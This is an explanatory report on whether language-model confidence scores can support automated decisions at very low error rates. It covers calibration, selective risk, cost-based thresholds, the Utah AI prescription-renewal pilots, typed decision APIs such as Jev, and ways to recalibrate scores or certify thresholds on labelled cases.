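# Can language model confidence support decisions that require very low error rates?

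## Confidence scores, calibration and very low error rates

A confidence score is a number that software attaches to a language model's answer and treats as the probability that the answer is right. Programs act on an answer automatically when the score is high and pass the case to a person when the score is low. This method suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as choosing the department for a customer's message or checking a contract for a termination clause. People disagree about whether it still works when only one automatic decision in a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand may be wrong. Some think a well-trained score is enough, others think the system needs a threshold certified on labelled cases, and others think it needs evidence that does not come from the model's confidence at all.

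A company uses a model to sort customer messages. A customer writes that the company charged her card twice in March. A program sends the model her message and a list of departments, and the model returns "billing, 0.97". This is above the company's threshold of 0.95, so the program forwards the message to billing and nobody checks it. At 0.80, the message would have gone to a clerk. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) uses the output "billing, 0.97" as its opening example. The paper audits typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller supplies and generate no text.

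Since January 2026, Utah has been testing an AI system from Doctronic that handles prescription renewals. The system checks a patient's existing prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The system must also refer cases to a physician when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no numbers for these thresholds, which may not be probabilities. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), the AI refers a patient to a physician when it is uncertain.

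### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one as text, which is called *verbalized confidence*. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and the model's own answer, then asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The program records a reply of 97 as 0.97.

*Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns as it writes, so nobody has to ask the model for a score. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "billing" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.97, the confidence score is 0.97. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.95, the joint probability is their product, 0.931. Long answers would always look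 doubtful by this measure, so many researchers correct for length, which here means taking the square root and getting 0.965. In another variant, researchers show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of the token for "true" as the score.

The third source is agreement between repeated samples. The program asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation. If nine runs answer "billing" and one answers "technical support", the score is 0.9. Researchers also combine methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the majority answer from 4 runs, or 32 on hard competition mathematics, and averages the verbalized scores of the runs that gave it. Plain agreement is awkward to use at very low error rates because ten runs can only yield multiples of 0.1,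 and a score of 0.999 takes at least a thousand runs.

Earlier studies disagree about which source of confidence scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gives one reason, which is that the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized scores, or the reverse. A threshold therefore applies only to the score it was set on. Even one list of probabilities can give two different scores. For example, Jev, a commercial typed decision model, rescales its top probability so that an even spread over the options gives a confidence of zero. With five options, a top probability of 0.97 becomes a confidence of 0.9625.

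### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Of 1,000 messages that a calibrated model labels with confidence 0.97, about 970 have the right label. Calibration describes groups of answers, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular message, such as one about a double charge, belongs in billing.

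The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.93, and the other 400 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.75. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.032. This figure depends on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries.

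Buyers of a general-purpose model often have no calibration figures for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration results.

### Coverage and selective risk

A system accepts an answer, meaning it acts on it without review, when the answer's confidence is at or above a threshold. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases. If a system that routes messages accepts 8,000 of 10,000 and sends 40 of them to the wrong department, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 0.5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is useful, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.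 A "very low error rate" here means a selective risk of 1% or less, with 0.1% and 0.01% as the harder cases.

Operators pay for coverage, which can depend heavily on what one counts. TechTarget reports that in the first months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data, reported by the Utah broadcaster KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, or under 26%, between January and September. These figures are compatible because a recommendation is not yet a completed renewal, but they would lead to very different staffing plans.

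If a system is calibrated, its confidence threshold sets an upper bound on its selective risk. A system that accepts only answers at 0.99 or above has a selective risk of at most 1%, and usually less, because many accepted answers score higher than 0.99. A target of 1% may therefore permit a lower threshold. For example, if half the accepted answers have confidence 0.985 and half have 0.999, the selective risk is 0.8%, even though half of the answers each carry a risk of 1.5%. This is acceptable only if the operator cares about the average risk rather than the risk of each decision.

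### Why calibration is different from ranking

Two invented models show how far calibration and usefulness can come apart. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right.

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of its answers are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.9 or lower accepts every answer, with a 10% error rate, and any higher threshold accepts none, so the operator cannot get a 1% error rate on accepted answers by changing the threshold.

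Model B assigns a confidence of 0.65 to each of its 900 right answers and 0.35 to each of its 100 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated. Answers at 0.65 are always right and answers at 0.35 are always wrong, so confidence differs from accuracy by 0.35 in both groups, and the ECE is also 0.35. Yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, giving 90% coverage with no errors. An operator would need labelled cases to find that threshold, because reading the scores as probabilities would not reveal it. An operator who wanted 99% accuracy and set the threshold at 0.99 would accept nothing.

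Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, draw the same contrast and conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selecting answers well. Unlike Model A, Model B has good *ranking*, meaning that its right answers score above its wrong ones. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model B's AUROC is 1 and Model A's is 0.5. Real systems lie in between. Brom and Li tested Jev and several versions of Laya, a typed decision model with openly available weights, on requests to voice assistants, and found AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96.

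The standard fix for a miscalibrated model is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant, fitted on labelled cases, before turning them into probabilities. This makes all the answers more confident or all of them less confident, but mostly keeps them in the same order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models with an ideal that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. A model with 90% accuracy and that ideal order makes no errors up to 90% coverage, and at 95% coverage its accuracy is 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. On image and text benchmarks, temperature scaling improved calibration but did little to bring models closer to the ideal. If a model's error rate doesn't fall to 0.1% at any useful coverage, rescaling the same scores will not get it there.

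### The threshold that costs imply

Calibration does earn its keep when the operator has to choose a threshold, because it allows a choice based on costs alone. Let a wrong automatic action cost Ce and a review cost Cr. For an answer with calibrated confidence p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Ce, since the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. Sending it to a person costs Cr. Acting is cheaper when

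(1 − p) × Ce < Cr, that is, when p > 1 − Cr/Ce.

If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the system should act without review only when its confidence is above 0.9. The threshold rises to 0.99 if a wrong action costs as much as 100 reviews, and to 0.999 if it costs as much as 1,000. Brom and Li prove that, for a calibrated model, no other rule based on the confidence score alone has a lower expected cost.

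The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get a share r of cases wrong, a review costs Cr + r × Ce, and the threshold drops to 1 − Cr/Ce − r. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review and reviewers err in 1% of cases, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.989. An operator who demands 0.999 without knowing the reviewers' error rate may be paying to send cases to reviewers who are more likely than the model to get them wrong.

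Calibration matters more as the cost ratio grows. Brom and Li measured the rule's cost per case in units of one review, so sending every case to a person would cost 1. At 10 to 1, the cost for Jev was 0.248 with the formula's threshold, close to the 0.234 achieved with a threshold tuned on labelled data. For the multilingual version of Laya, which is overconfident as released, the cost was 0.99 before temperature scaling and 0.79 after it. At 100 to 1, the same model's cost was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after it, both worse than using no automation. A single temperature also doesn't reliably correct the highest confidence scores. For the English version of Laya at 100 to 1, scaling raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01, though that result rests on five accepted errors against one.

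Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in about three quarters of its answers one option has a reported probability of 1.00. That figure can represent any probability from 0.995 up, so a caller cannot apply a threshold of 0.999.

### Why a small calibration error says little at the top

A model can have an ECE of 0.02 and still miss a strict error target, because ECE averages over all answers, while a strict threshold uses only the most confident ones. Suppose the top bin holds 5% of the answers and 4% of those are wrong. Even if the model gave every answer in the bin a confidence of 1.00, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.04, and the bin would add only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 to the ECE. Among 100,000 answers, the bin would hold 5,000, of which 200 would be wrong, whereas a target of 0.1% would allow five.

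Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin. Brom and Li use 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, so the top bin runs from about 0.933 to 1 and groups answers that a cost rule would treat very differently. For example, half the answers in it might have confidence 0.94 and be right 98% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.999 and are right 96% of the time. Average confidence would be 0.9695 and accuracy 0.97, so the bin would look almost perfectly calibrated even though the answers at 0.999 were wrong forty times as often as their score implies.

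Measured results show the same mismatch of scale. On 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev had an ECE of 0.020 and made 6 errors among the 819 answers with confidence of 0.97 or more, a rate of 0.7%. On the English versions, the ECE was 0.019, with 5 errors among 862 such answers, or 0.6%. These error rates are consistent with the confidence scores and good for an operator who can accept 1%, but they are several times too high for a target of 0.1%. The ECE can't show whether a system meets that target, because it is some twenty times larger than the target error rate.

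### Volume and repeated steps

The acceptable error rate depends on how many decisions the system makes and whether they build on one another. The table shows the three levels. In the last two columns, errors at different steps are assumed to be independent.

| Error rate per decision | Wrong decisions per million accepted | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
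|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% | 90% |

The 37% in the first row is 0.99 to the power 100. An AI agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish only about one in three 100-step tasks without a mistake. To finish 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it needs an error rate of about 0.01% per step. These figures assume, as a simplification, that errors are independent. If the same kind of input causes most of the errors, they fall in fewer tasks, and more tasks are free of mistakes than the table suggests. Some mistakes are also harmless, or a later step catches them. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that in a chain of model calls, one component's overconfident mistakes pass directly into the steps that follow.

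The column on volume needs no assumption about independence, and it illustrates a common medical objection to the Utah pilot. Doctronic says that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time; a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) replied that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. If every mismatch were an error, 0.8% would mean 8,000 errors per million decisions. The 99.2% figure is also less precise than it looks, and it comes from a different task from refilling prescriptions. In Doctronic's proposal to the state, it is the share of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's, so it rests on only four mismatches.

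### What regulators have asked for

Utah has set numerical thresholds for a second programme of this kind, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance medicines such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. The AI must also hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, regardless of its confidence in the renewal.

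The requirement is at the loosest of the three levels, around 1%. Audits of this size could hardly support a much stricter one, because at a true error rate of 0.1%, a thousand requests would contain only one error on average. The requirement also measures agreement, which is not quite the same as accuracy. A physician who has just read the AI's recommendation may agree with it even when it is wrong, and two careful physicians may disagree about a borderline renewal.

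Doctronic's own agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The sample was small, and the company's own doctors assessed it. That rate would have failed Legion's first test by a wide margin, but it does not mean that 9% of the renewals were dangerous. About three months into the pilot, a status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", based on Doctronic's analyses.

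## The case for acting on a confidence score trained to be calibrated

Utah's physicians check a fixed number of the AI's decisions and then mostly step back. A good enough confidence score would be more useful, because physicians could review only the cases that need them. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, makes the case for relying on such a score. Diogo Almeida founded TypeSafe, the company behind Jev. He argues that models that chat well have automated little because even a model that is right 95% of the time may be unable to take over a task if nothing shows which 5% of its answers are wrong.

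Suppose a model gets 9,500 of 10,000 cases right. Without a useful confidence score, the operator must either accept 500 errors or pay people to check every case. Suppose the model also gives 8,000 of its answers an average confidence of 0.999 and the other 2,000 an average of 0.754, and each average matches the share of answers that are correct. The operator can then accept the 8,000, which contain about eight errors, and have staff check the 2,000 that contain the other 492. The score lets the operator automate four fifths of the work at an error rate of 0.1%, even though the model is no more accurate.

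A calibrated score is also available for questions that nobody has asked before. A company that adds a department to its list has no labelled messages for the new list, but if the model is calibrated on such questions, a score of 0.999 still means a 99.9% chance that the answer is correct. The threshold can also vary with the stakes. A program can use the cost formula to set a threshold of 0.95 for a $20 refund and 0.999 for a $20,000 one, without new data.

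### What the decision services return

Jev answers three types of question. For a *choice*, it picks one of up to 255 options and returns a probability for each. For a *score*, it places the input on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 levels. For a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a *noul*, it returns the probability that the answer is yes. Because the calling program supplies the options, Jev cannot invent one, but it can still pick the wrong one.

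OpenAI made a similar service generally available in October 2026. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a faster way to put "questions with bounded answers" to the model GPT-6 Luna. It has the same three types of question under slightly different names. The developer Simon Willison sent it a picture of pelicans and asked whether the picture contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0 (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*). *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) lists the service's probabilities as having two decimals, so 0.0 could stand for anything below 0.005.

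Google followed in November with an API whose decisions Choi and Yu call "calibrated" in *Gemini Decisions API* (2026). One request can hold up to 1,000 questions about the same text, image or recording, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches an API that quickly scores yes/no, multiple-choice and rubric questions* (2026).

Customers already use confidence scores to decide which cases a person should see. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an executive at the document company Box describes classifying business documents automatically and sending the lower-confidence ones to reviewers. An engineer at Datadog describes scoring the risk of an AI agent's commands before they run. Box tested the API on 30 insurance certificates and found the same accuracy as OpenAI's ordinary interface at about five times the speed. Thirty cases are enough to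 establish the speed but far too few to reveal an error rate of 1%.

The suggested thresholds are also fairly loose. *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial* (Ganglani, 2026) suggests acting on a yes/no answer at 0.9 or above and passing anything between 0.4 and 0.6 to a more expensive model. With a calibrated score, the 0.9 threshold allows up to one error in ten, which is reasonable for sorting support tickets, where someone will notice a mistake and move the ticket.

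### How training produces a probability

The first stage of a language model's training gives good reason to expect useful probabilities from it. The model predicts the next token of a text and receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, after a certain passage, the next token is "billing" 70% of the time and one other token the rest of the time. A model that gives "billing" a probability of 0.7 and the other token 0.3 receives an average penalty of 0.61. The average rises to 0.69 if the model gives "billing" 0.5, and to 0.93 if it gives "billing" 0.95, because the penalty is then very large whenever the other token appears. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. A formula with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and this one is the log score.

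The Brier score, which is also proper, charges the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. For an answer that is right 90% of the time, the average penalty is 0.09 if the model reports 0.9, 0.10 if it reports 1 and 0.25 if it reports 0.5.

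The Brier and log scores differ greatly when confidence is close to 1. If an answer has a 0.999 probability of being right and a model reports 0.9999, the model understates the risk tenfold. This raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0009², less than one millionth, and the expected log penalty by about 0.0014. Both expected penalties are lowest when the model reports the true probability, but the Brier score provides almost no training signal for distinguishing one error in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

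Later training can undo the calibration from the first stage. Developers usually then train the model to produce replies that people rate highly, which adjusts its probabilities to win high ratings. If raters prefer "billing" 70% of the time, always giving that answer gets the highest average rating, so the probability the model gives "billing" drifts towards 1. Developers normally limit how far this training can move the model from its starting point, which slows the drift but doesn't remove the incentive.

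Early measurements fit this account. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.007 before this later training to 0.074 after it, on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly overconfident, but that a single temperature correction restored most of its calibration.

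### Rewarding calibration directly

Since 2025, researchers have included a scoring rule in the reward used to train models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give an answer and a verbalized confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on q. The paper reports that this method greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas rewarding only correctness made calibration worse.

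The choice of scoring rule matters because the model controls the answer as well as the confidence. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states that confidence, its average reward after the Brier penalty is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving its most probable answer. With the log score instead, an answer that is right half the time would receive an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would receive 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule, meaning one with a maximum penalty. The Brier score is bounded, but it barely penalizes misstating the error rate tenfold at a confidence of 0.999. A different bounded rule could penalize errors near the top of the scale more heavily.

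Other researchers use rewards that favor declining to answer over answering wrongly. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the model is more likely right than wrong, so the implied threshold is only 0.5. Kalai and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) how to set a stricter threshold, t. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 9 for a threshold of 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. With a penalty of 999, the result of a training run would depend on a few very rare, heavily penalized mistakes.

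TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Almeida describes its aim as "epistemically honest probabilities" and promises that higher confidence means higher accuracy. Outsiders can test that promise without knowing how the method works.

### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test, reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. For less than ten dollars, they sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, covering tasks from film reviews to contract clauses. They wrote one question template for each dataset, tried it on 20 separate examples and then left it unchanged, so the results show what a user gets without tuning anything.

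Jev was well calibrated on choice questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, but the median ECE for a single dataset was also 0.028. The unweighted average across datasets was higher, at 0.061, because a few datasets were much worse. Calibration was poorest where accuracy was low. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, meaning that its average top probability was higher than its accuracy.

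Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well. The table gives accuracy for all answers, the most confident 80%, and the most confident half.

| Dataset | Task | All answers | 80% coverage | 50% coverage | Selective risk at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language ID | name the language of a text | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest continuation | 95.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
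| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 96.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| SIB-200 | topic, in 205 language varieties | 81.5% | 91.5% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Banking77 | 77 kinds of bank enquiry | 79.7% | 88.8% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ANLI | whether one text follows from another | 73.9% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Emotion | emotion in a short message | 58.5% | 64.2% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

The Banking77 result is good enough for an operator who can accept a 4% error rate. Half the enquiries need no human, and the error rate on them is less than a fifth of what it would be without the score. The results are much weaker at very low error rates. At 80% coverage, 17 of the 22 datasets had a selective risk above 2%, or very close to twice the loosest target considered here. At 50% coverage, only five datasets had a selective risk of 1% or below: the first three in the table, a set of science questions and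 another set of film reviews.

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the datasets. The Emotion labels, for example, are based on hashtags, which are a poor guide to what a writer felt, and no confidence score can predict a wrong label. The results may also overstate Jev's accuracy, because it could have seen some of these public questions in training. It scored 94.3% on the calculation-heavy parts of MMLU and 91.3% on the rest, even though it doesn't write out its working and TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic as a weakness. Two open-weight language models did worse on the calculation-heavy parts than on the rest. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw the questions in training, and they treat its results on older English benchmarks with caution.

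The best evidence for acting on a confidence score trained to be calibrated comes from blackjack, where the right move can be computed exactly from the visible cards. Jev chose the best move in 90.0% of its decisions overall, and in 99.9% of the 3,167 decisions where its top probability was at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 was enough to reduce the error rate to about 0.1%. The result did not extend to games in which a player has to remember or plan. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Jev's top probability averaged 0.43, but Jev matched the expert's move only 17.9% of the time, partly because the expert searches rooms in a fixed order. On a slippery grid where moves can go astray, the score barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones, averaging 0.70 for right moves and 0.69 for wrong ones.

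### Comparing models, and the cost of too little confidence

Special training may not be the main reason for Jev's good calibration. Deußer and colleagues gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model, and used the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. Its pooled ECE on choice questions was 0.063, more than twice Jev's, mainly because of the large multilingual datasets. But averaged over the 33 datasets with choice or yes/no questions, the two models' ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.074. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B was badly overconfident, with an average top probability of 0.936 and an accuracy of 72.8%. Li and colleagues tested eighteen systems, most of them typed decision models, on choosing an AI agent's next action and found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6%, so a model's output format is a poor guide to its calibration.

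Some models are underconfident. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested models on support tickets, phishing emails and similar items that a program generates from explicit rules, so the labels follow from the rules and the items cannot have been in anyone's training data. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample, so for each model they simulated a perfectly calibrated one with the same confidence scores 200 times and compared the real ECE with the simulated average. Almost every model's ECE was above that average on almost every question, often several times as high. Jev was underconfident on all six questions in the main test, as were the models in Kev, an openly available family. Laya was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong.

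Underconfidence can make a decision rule fail. In the phishing test, a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule flags any email whose probability of being phishing is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev ranked the emails well, but it gave nearly all the legitimate ones a probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of them legitimate.

Something similar happened with ticket priority, where setting a priority too low costs twice as much per level as setting it too high. Suppose a ticket belongs at level 2, and the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to level 2 and 0.38 to level 3. Choosing level 2 has an expected cost of 0.38 × 2 = 0.76 and choosing level 3 has an expected cost of 0.62, so the rule picks level 3 even though level 2 is correct. Applying the rule to Jev's probabilities cost 2,300 per 10,000 decisions, compared with 1,080 for taking its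 top answer. The rule saved money for some weaker models, including the mid-sized Kev model, where it cut the cost from 8,980 to 5,000.

### Calibration depends on the data

These results hint at a general objection made in *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026), which is that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies can define spam the same way but receive very different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, and that probability may be right for one and wrong for the other.

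A calibrated score can become much too high when the event it predicts is rarer than it was in the calibration data. Suppose a model is calibrated on mail that is half spam, and it gives a certain kind of message a spam probability of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1. At a second company, only 5% of mail is spam, but spam and legitimate messages each look the same as at the first. The odds there are 32 × (5/95), or about 1.7 to 1, so the true probability is 0.63. If the second company blocked messages with that score, it would block more than one legitimate message for every two spam messages.

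The objection is weaker when the text makes the answer clear. If a message plainly asks for a refund, it hardly matters how many other customers do. When Sharma and colleagues raised the share of angry customers in their tickets, Jev and the larger Kev models maintained their accuracy, while Laya became less accurate. But an operator needs the score most in ambiguous cases, and Jev handled those poorly. In one test, the researchers removed the customer's service tier from the ticket, which left two priority levels equally plausible. A calibrated model would give each level a score of about 0.5, but Jev's higher score averaged 0.89.

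Molas also cites a report that Jev gave a 0.92 probability of heads for a coin described as fair. A change in the data cannot explain this error, because the right probability was in the question.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

A second objection is that Jev answers each question in a request separately, so its answers to related questions may not agree. When asked whether a customer was angry and then whether the customer was not angry, Jev and the larger Kev models gave probabilities that added up to about 1, but Laya gave much the same answer to both questions. But Jev's accuracy on phishing fell by 23 points when Sharma and colleagues asked whether it was safe to treat a message as genuine, instead of whether the message was phishing. In another test, Jev rated the severity of the violation as zero for a third of the requests it had just correctly identified as policy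 violations.

Jev's average probabilities are also inconsistent across question formats. Deußer and colleagues found that when a request asks about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions in one comment, Jev's average probability of yes was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. At those rates, Jev's probabilities would imply about six emotions per comment, when only about one applied. On single yes/no questions, Jev's average was slightly too low, at 0.465 when 51.8% of the answers were yes. A threshold of 0.9 therefore means different things for different forms of the same question.

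One good reply is to ask narrow questions and combine the answers with ordinary code. Li and colleagues tested this on generated cases in which an ordered list of rules determines the right action. Jev answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly but chose the right action in only 79.1% of cases. When a program applied the rules to those answers, 99.6% of the actions were right. Giving the answers back to Jev with the original question raised its accuracy to 96.8%. Doing so only when its initial confidence was below 0.7 raised accuracy to 93.2%, so Jev had made many of the correctable mistakes with higher confidence. The method with code requires explicit rules. On realistic cases without written rules, adding Jev's answers to the question raised its accuracy by just 2.1 points, from 80.6%.

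### Recalibration on the user's own labels

The usual reply to both objections is to correct the scores on local data, which Molas recommends and considers cheap. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, takes four steps:

1. Collect cases from the system's real traffic, have people label them, and split them into two halves.
2. Choose a temperature T. Raise each option's probability to the power 1/T, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. This is equivalent to dividing the model's raw scores by T.
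3. On the first half, calculate the average log penalty for many values of T and keep the value with the lowest.
4. Apply that T to the second half and check that confidence now matches accuracy.

If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which are 0.985 and 0.173. Dividing by their sum turns the 0.97 into 0.85. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities instead, and after dividing by the new sum, the 0.97 becomes 0.999. An overconfident model therefore needs a temperature above 1, and an underconfident model needs one below 1. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev needed a temperature below 1 on all six questions.

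Temperature scaling cannot fix the spam example, because the second company needs every score lowered, and with two options temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Molas suggests Platt scaling, which fits two numbers instead of one and can shift the scores as well as stretch them. Molas thinks a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. That seems right for the middle of the scale, where errors are common, but 300 answers with an error rate of 0.1% will usually contain no errors.

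The fitting procedure breaks down if every answer in the first half is right. The log penalty then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the correction that minimizes it is to report complete certainty about everything. Sharma and colleagues treat such a fit as invalid. Rounding causes another problem, since a reported probability of 1.00 stays at 1.00 at every temperature, and most of Jev's answers on the voice-assistant requests were reported at 1.00.

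A single correction also won't work for a whole system. Sharma and colleagues found that the direction of the error changed between questions put to the same model, and they conclude that users must correct each type of question and each individual question separately. A company with 50 routing questions then needs 50 sets of labels, and it can't rely on the score for a new question. Rewording a question may mean starting again, because different phrasings of the same priority rule changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points. Once a company has labelled cases for a question, it can count the errors above a proposed threshold without assuming that the scores are probabilities.

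## The case for certifying a threshold on labelled cases

The second view relies on counting errors this way. The score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones often enough to be useful.

Model B in the first section is an extreme case, with bad calibration and perfect ranking. An operator with labels for its 1,000 answers would see that a threshold of 0.65 accepts 900 answers, all correct. If the true error rate above that threshold were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 900 answers would be 0.99 to the power 900, or about 1 in 8,500. The operator can therefore promise an error rate below 1% with high confidence. No test would support the same promise for Model A, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

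Brom and Li found much the same with real models. With a rule that counts errors, a fine-tuned version of Laya could decide 883 of 1,000 requests alone after temperature scaling and 882 without it. But scaling raised the number for another version from 180 to 277, because a change of temperature can alter the order of the answers when there are more than two options.

### From Chow's rule to selection with guaranteed risk

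Pattern recognition researchers studied when to reject doubtful cases long before language models existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that knows the true probability of each category. The system accepts the most probable category if its probability reaches a fixed level, and otherwise rejects the case. The cost formula in the first section, 1 − Cr/Ce, is one way to set that level.

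Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 makes the system reject another 2% of all cases. If the probabilities are correct, 4 to 5% of those cases would have been errors, so the share of all cases that end in error falls by about 0.09 percentage points. Adding up such steps from the top of the scale gives the error rate at any threshold without any labels.

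The calculation fails if the probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not then give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. Setting these thresholds takes a lot of labels. Brom and Li tried it on requests to voice assistants, with 59 categories and about 17 labelled cases in each. At a 1% target, a rule that required statistical evidence accepted nothing, while a rule that relied only on the observed error rates missed the target in 34 to 85% of trials.

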